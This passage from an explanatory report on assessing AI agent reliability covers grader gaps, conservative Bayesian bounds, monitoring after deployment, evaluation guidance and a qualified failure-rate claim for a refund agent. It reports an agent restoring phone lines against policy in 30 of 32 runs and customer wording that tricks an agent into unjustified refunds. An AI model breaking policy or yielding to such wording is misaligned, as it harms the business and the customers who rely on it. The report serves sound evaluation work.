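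One rule forbids restoring a phone line after the records show that its contract has ended. This situation arose in 32 runs, and the agent restored the line in 30 of them. The grader passed 22 of those 30. Further checks, such as whether what the agent had read supported its actions, brought the number of runs with at least one warning to 407. Huang does not treat the other 49 as compliant, because each check can find only the kind of failure it was written for.

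Huang's "assurance ledger" records whether the evidence for each requirement is an exact guarantee, a result on a particular set of runs, a bound on risk or only a description. It then lists the requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Seven of the 20 rules had no violations in the 456 runs, which establishes them for those runs only.

One of the seven rules allows at most one tool call per message. Treating the 114 tasks as the independent units gives a 95% upper bound of 2.6% on its violation rate, compared with 0.66% if all 456 runs were independent. The 2.6% bound would apply to real customers only if the tasks were a random sample of their requests, and it would cover only the literal wording of the rule. Another of the seven rules requires the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling more data. In one run the agent complied by checking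 twice, but sold a top-up after seeing that the customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes.

To bound the rate of policy violations, the tester therefore needs to bound both the failures that the grader reports and the violations that it misses. If the rate of reported failures is at most 10% and the rate of missed violations is at most 4%, the total violation rate is at most 14%. If each bound has 95% confidence, the combined bound has at least 90% confidence, even if the two pieces of evidence are dependent.

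### When the agent or its surroundings change

Huang also considers a gate, a small program that refuses any call to restore a line whose contract has ended. It would have blocked all 30 violations, and it guarantees that the agent follows that rule as long as every such call passes through it. But adding the gate changes the system, and nobody has observed what the agent does after a refusal, so Huang carries over none of the results for the other 19 rules.

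Pan and colleagues are less strict, since they would retest only the parts that a change affects. This is practical when the shop lengthens the payment tool's time limit, but much less so when it changes the model, because a new model could alter every step of a run.

A provider can also replace a hosted model without changing its name, so the shop should fix the model version where it can and record it with every run. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite an earlier result that, after an update, it is more cautious to keep the old version's failures in the record and assume that the repair made no difference than to start counting again. If a tester initially considers every failure rate equally plausible, 4,602 clean runs are enough for a 99% probability that the next 46 will also be clean. With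 one failure in the record, the total needed rises to 9,229. For an agent, even assuming that the repair made no difference may be optimistic, because a new instruction that fixes one task can make others worse.

Changes outside the agent matter as much. A new returns policy can make a previously correct refund decision wrong, even if the model and tools stay the same. Some agents also change themselves, for instance by saving notes from earlier runs. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting self-update as a new version that must be requalified. The shop could instead erase the notes after every run, if it tested the agent that way.

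Customers adapt too. Suppose one request in 1,000 uses a wording that always tricks the agent into an unjustified refund. If the wording spreads online until 3% of requests use it, the failure rate rises by almost 3 percentage points, even though the agent hasn't changed since the shop tested it. After months of good results, staff may also start approving payments without reading them. The shop cannot see either change in requests recorded before the launch.

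The shop therefore has to keep measuring. The earlier paired runs gave an estimated failure rate of 13.6%. At that rate, a weekly review of 200 random requests should find about 27 failures, and a rule to investigate at 38 or more would cause a false alarm in about one week in 50. If the failure rate rose to 20%, the count would reach 38 in about two weeks out of three. Increases in rare failures are much harder to detect. If wrong payments doubled from one in 1,000 requests to one in 500, the share of weeks in which the review found any would rise only from 18% to 33%.

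A failure count must be reported with the number of requests, and failures can vary from week to week by more than chance would produce. Pan and colleagues found such excess variation between months in road tests of self-driving cars, where they counted how often the cars left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate of these events per mile appeared to be falling slightly, but the trend was no longer distinguishable from zero once they allowed for the excess variation.

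### How doubt limits a claim

Suppose an assessor has considered all this evidence and is 95% confident that an agent's failure rate is below 0.001, but can say nothing about the other 5%. Bishop and colleagues calculate the highest probability of failure on the next run that is consistent with such a belief. In the worst case, there is a 95% chance that the failure rate is exactly 0.001 and a 5% chance that the agent always fails:

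0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.05095

The conservative probability of failure on the next run is therefore about 0.051, or 51 times the claimed limit. In general, if y is the limit and x is the doubt that the agent meets it, the result is x + y − xy. When x is much larger than y, the result is approximately x. To reduce the result to 0.001, the assessor would need 99.91% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.0001.

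Here x is a degree of belief. A 95% confidence level from a test describes how often the method gives a correct bound, so the assessor has to decide whether to adopt it as a degree of belief about this agent, and must also add any doubt about the premises. If the assessor allows 5% for chance and 2% for doubt about each of the five premises, the total doubt could be as high as 15%. Unlimited simulated runs would remove the 5% for chance but leave up to 10% from the premises.

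All later runs share this doubt, so it does not accumulate as independent failures would. In the original example, the chance of at least one failure in the next ten runs is at most 5.9%. Treating 0.051 as an independent risk on each run would give 41%. Bishop and colleagues warn against reusing a conservative figure this way, because each quantity has its own worst case.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

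An agent that always failed would not get through a single run, so even a little successful operation rules out the worst case behind the 0.051. Conservative Bayesian inference takes this into account. It considers every prior distribution that agrees with what the assessor has stated, updates each one with the observed runs, and reports the least favourable answer. For an assessor with 95% confidence in a failure rate below 0.001, Bishop and colleagues' formula gives these results:

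| Further runs without a failure | Highest probability of failure on the next run |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |

The further runs cannot include those behind the assessor's original 95% confidence, since that would count them twice. They must also represent real use and be graded without error. If the remaining 5% doubt is about the simulator, another 1,000 failure-free simulated runs will not reduce it, because an agent could pass all of them and still fail with every customer. Ten successful requests from real customers would be far more informative.

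The figure never falls below 0.1%, however many clean runs follow, because the assessor has not said how likely lower failure rates are. Bishop and colleagues think a real expert would find this too pessimistic. One remedy is for the assessor to state a probability that the system has no faults. In one of their examples, an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0005. After 1,000 clean runs, the conservative figure is 0.000504. If the 99% includes a 90% probability that the system has no faults, the figure falls to 0.000032. Such a belief would be hard to defend for a language model, but it might be reasonable for a few lines of ordinary code, such as a gate that blocks one forbidden action.

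Specialists disagree about how useful these bounds are. Bishop and colleagues consider the bound that uses no operating evidence too conservative for practical use, but find the later bounds more promising. In Salako and Muhammad's analysis, a single failure can reduce the guaranteed probability of future success to zero, no matter how many successes accompany it, if the assessor has stated too little about the likely failure rates. They think it is misguided to call even this result too conservative, because the method is only as pessimistic as the assessor's stated beliefs and observations allow.

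Their figures show that the required number of clean runs depends heavily on the prior. If the assessor believes that every failure rate is equally plausible, 4,602 clean runs are enough. If the assessor is willing to state only three of the probabilities that this belief implies, the requirement rises to 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from assumptions about the shape of the prior between those points. An assessor who can't defend that shape has no good reason to use the smaller number.

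A worst-case failure rate can still mislead the shop when it is choosing between options. Comparing the agent's worst case with a clerk's average would favour the clerk, whose worst case nobody has calculated. Worst-case bounds are better suited to deciding whether an agent may do something irreversible than to forecasting how many refunds will go wrong.

These calculations also assume independent runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to test results that may be correlated. Citing related work, Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can have a large effect.

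### A simulated probability and a risk score

Some simulations combine probabilities with judgments about harm, and a decision-maker has to interpret the two differently. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, simulated 5,000 trajectories for a warehouse robot and 5,000 for a banking agent that processes loan documents. The trajectories came from a Markov model with states such as compromised, detected, contained and catastrophic, not from runs of a real robot or language model. Each trajectory began with a fault, such as corrupted sensor data, and lasted 0.75 seconds.

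| Result | Warehouse robot | Banking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds | 0.506 | 0.223 |
| Same probability under the baseline controls | 0.773 | 0.299 |
| Risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |
| 95th percentile of simulated risk scores | 6,766,279 | 2,348,066 |

The baseline probabilities follow from the reported effectiveness of the controls, which is the baseline probability divided by the controlled one.

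The 0.506 is the probability that the model reaches catastrophe within 0.75 seconds once the fault has occurred, not the share of all 0.75-second periods in which the robot has a catastrophe. If it were a simple share of 5,000 trajectories, its Monte Carlo error would be only 0.7 percentage points. But the paper uses parameters assigned by experts and leaves measuring them to future work, and errors in those values could be far larger. With measured values, a warehouse could estimate how often catastrophes would happen by multiplying the probability by the number of such faults per year. The bank would also need a longer period, since processing a loan takes much more than 0.75 seconds.

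The risk score multiplies the threat's frequency, reachability, exploitability, severity and potential for amplification, then divides the product by the effectiveness of the controls. Karim and colleagues state that the scores are only for comparison and are not calibrated to money or physical harm. A score of 2.6 million is not an expected loss of $2.6 million. The 95th percentile reflects the ranges assumed for the inputs, so it is not a loss that the warehouse would exceed 5% of the time.

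Comparing the two systems' scores is also less informative than it looks, because almost all of the difference comes from values assigned by hand. The robot's score is 2.65 times the banking agent's, and the product of its assigned severity and amplification values is 2.64 times the agent's. Comparing controls on the same system is safer because the severity cancels. The robot's controls reduce its score by about a third, which is the reduction in its probability of catastrophe.

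A decision-maker can reasonably use the model to choose what to investigate. Weakening the robot's detection or response raised its score most, and detection was the banking agent's most important control, so those are good places to start measuring. The score cannot support a rule such as "deploy below one million". *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) proposes accepting only decision rules whose simulated violation rate and average loss in the worst cases stay below set limits. A limit on losses makes sense only if the losses have real units, and the usefulness of both limits depends on how well the simulated scenarios match real ones.

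### What official guidance asks evaluators to report

Official guidance on AI evaluation covers much of the evidence for the premises. *Best Practice* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators state why they are testing and exactly what they are measuring, and that they make test conditions resemble real use as far as is practical. It also recommends comparing automatic grading with human judgments on a representative sample and documenting each change made while refining the procedure.

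The document does not cover the interpretation of results, the stage at which an evaluator would argue for a bound on failures in use. It also mostly leaves agents to other publications, including Rabanser and colleagues' work on agent reliability. According to a footnote, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity (whether results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility.

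American guidance gives more attention to statistics. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requested comments by 31 March 2026 on a draft known as AI 800-2. According to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims beyond a benchmark's intended scope. In a *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), Princeton University researchers submitted their findings on agent reliability as directly relevant to the draft.

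A companion publication, AI 800-3, covers the statistical model behind a score. NIST's *New Report* warns that common methods can rely on unstated assumptions, mix different meanings of performance or estimate uncertainty poorly. It proposes an explicit model, which NIST tried on simulated data and on results from 22 language models. This supports the premise about dependence, because anyone writing an explicit model has to specify which results vary together.

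Two other documents, both from NIST, are closer to the refund shop's situation. NIST (2026) took comments until October on TEVV-Athlon, a draft framework that ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes as a four-stage method for organizations to design their own evaluations. AI 800-4 collects current practices and problems in monitoring AI after deployment, which is relevant to the premise that nothing has changed. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* sets out disclosure principles for developers, governments and independent testers.

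### A qualified claim for the refund agent

In the shop's 200 paired runs, the agent did worse with real customers than in simulation, so the fourth premise is doubtful. The corrected estimate from those pairs is a failure rate of 13.6%, with a one-sided 95% upper bound of 17%. The 10,000 simulated requests alone had seemed to support a failure rate below 9.5%.

The real runs alone would have given a bound of about 20%. The shop could state its claim as follows:

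| Part of the claim | Statement |
|---|---|
| Claim | With 95% confidence, the agent fails on fewer than 17% of requests |
| Agent | Version 3, with a recorded model version, instructions, tools and harness, and a limit of 30 steps |
| Failure | Any wrong payment, breach of policy, unfinished request or need for staff to step in |
| Conditions | Refund requests in the proportions received in October 2026, except gift-card requests, which go to staff |
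| Evidence | 200 random real requests, of which the agent passed 168, and 10,000 simulated requests that include the same 200 |
| Grading | Two members of staff examined the trace and database for each real run and counted any disagreement as a failure |
| Wrong payments | None in the 200 real runs, so the rate is below 1.5% with 95% confidence |
| Assumptions outside the 95% | The staff's verdicts are correct, the 200 requests are independent, and supervision did not change how the agent behaved |
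| Not covered | Organized fraud, long payment outages, and customers who change their behaviour |
| Expiry | Any change to the agent or refund policy, 38 or more failures in a weekly review of 200 random requests, or 31 January 2027 |

Both bounds hold simultaneously with at least 90% confidence. They could justify letting the agent prepare refunds for staff to approve. If the shop wanted the agent to send payments on its own and would accept at most one wrong payment in 1,000 requests, the same version of the agent would need to handle about 3,000 real requests without a wrong payment.
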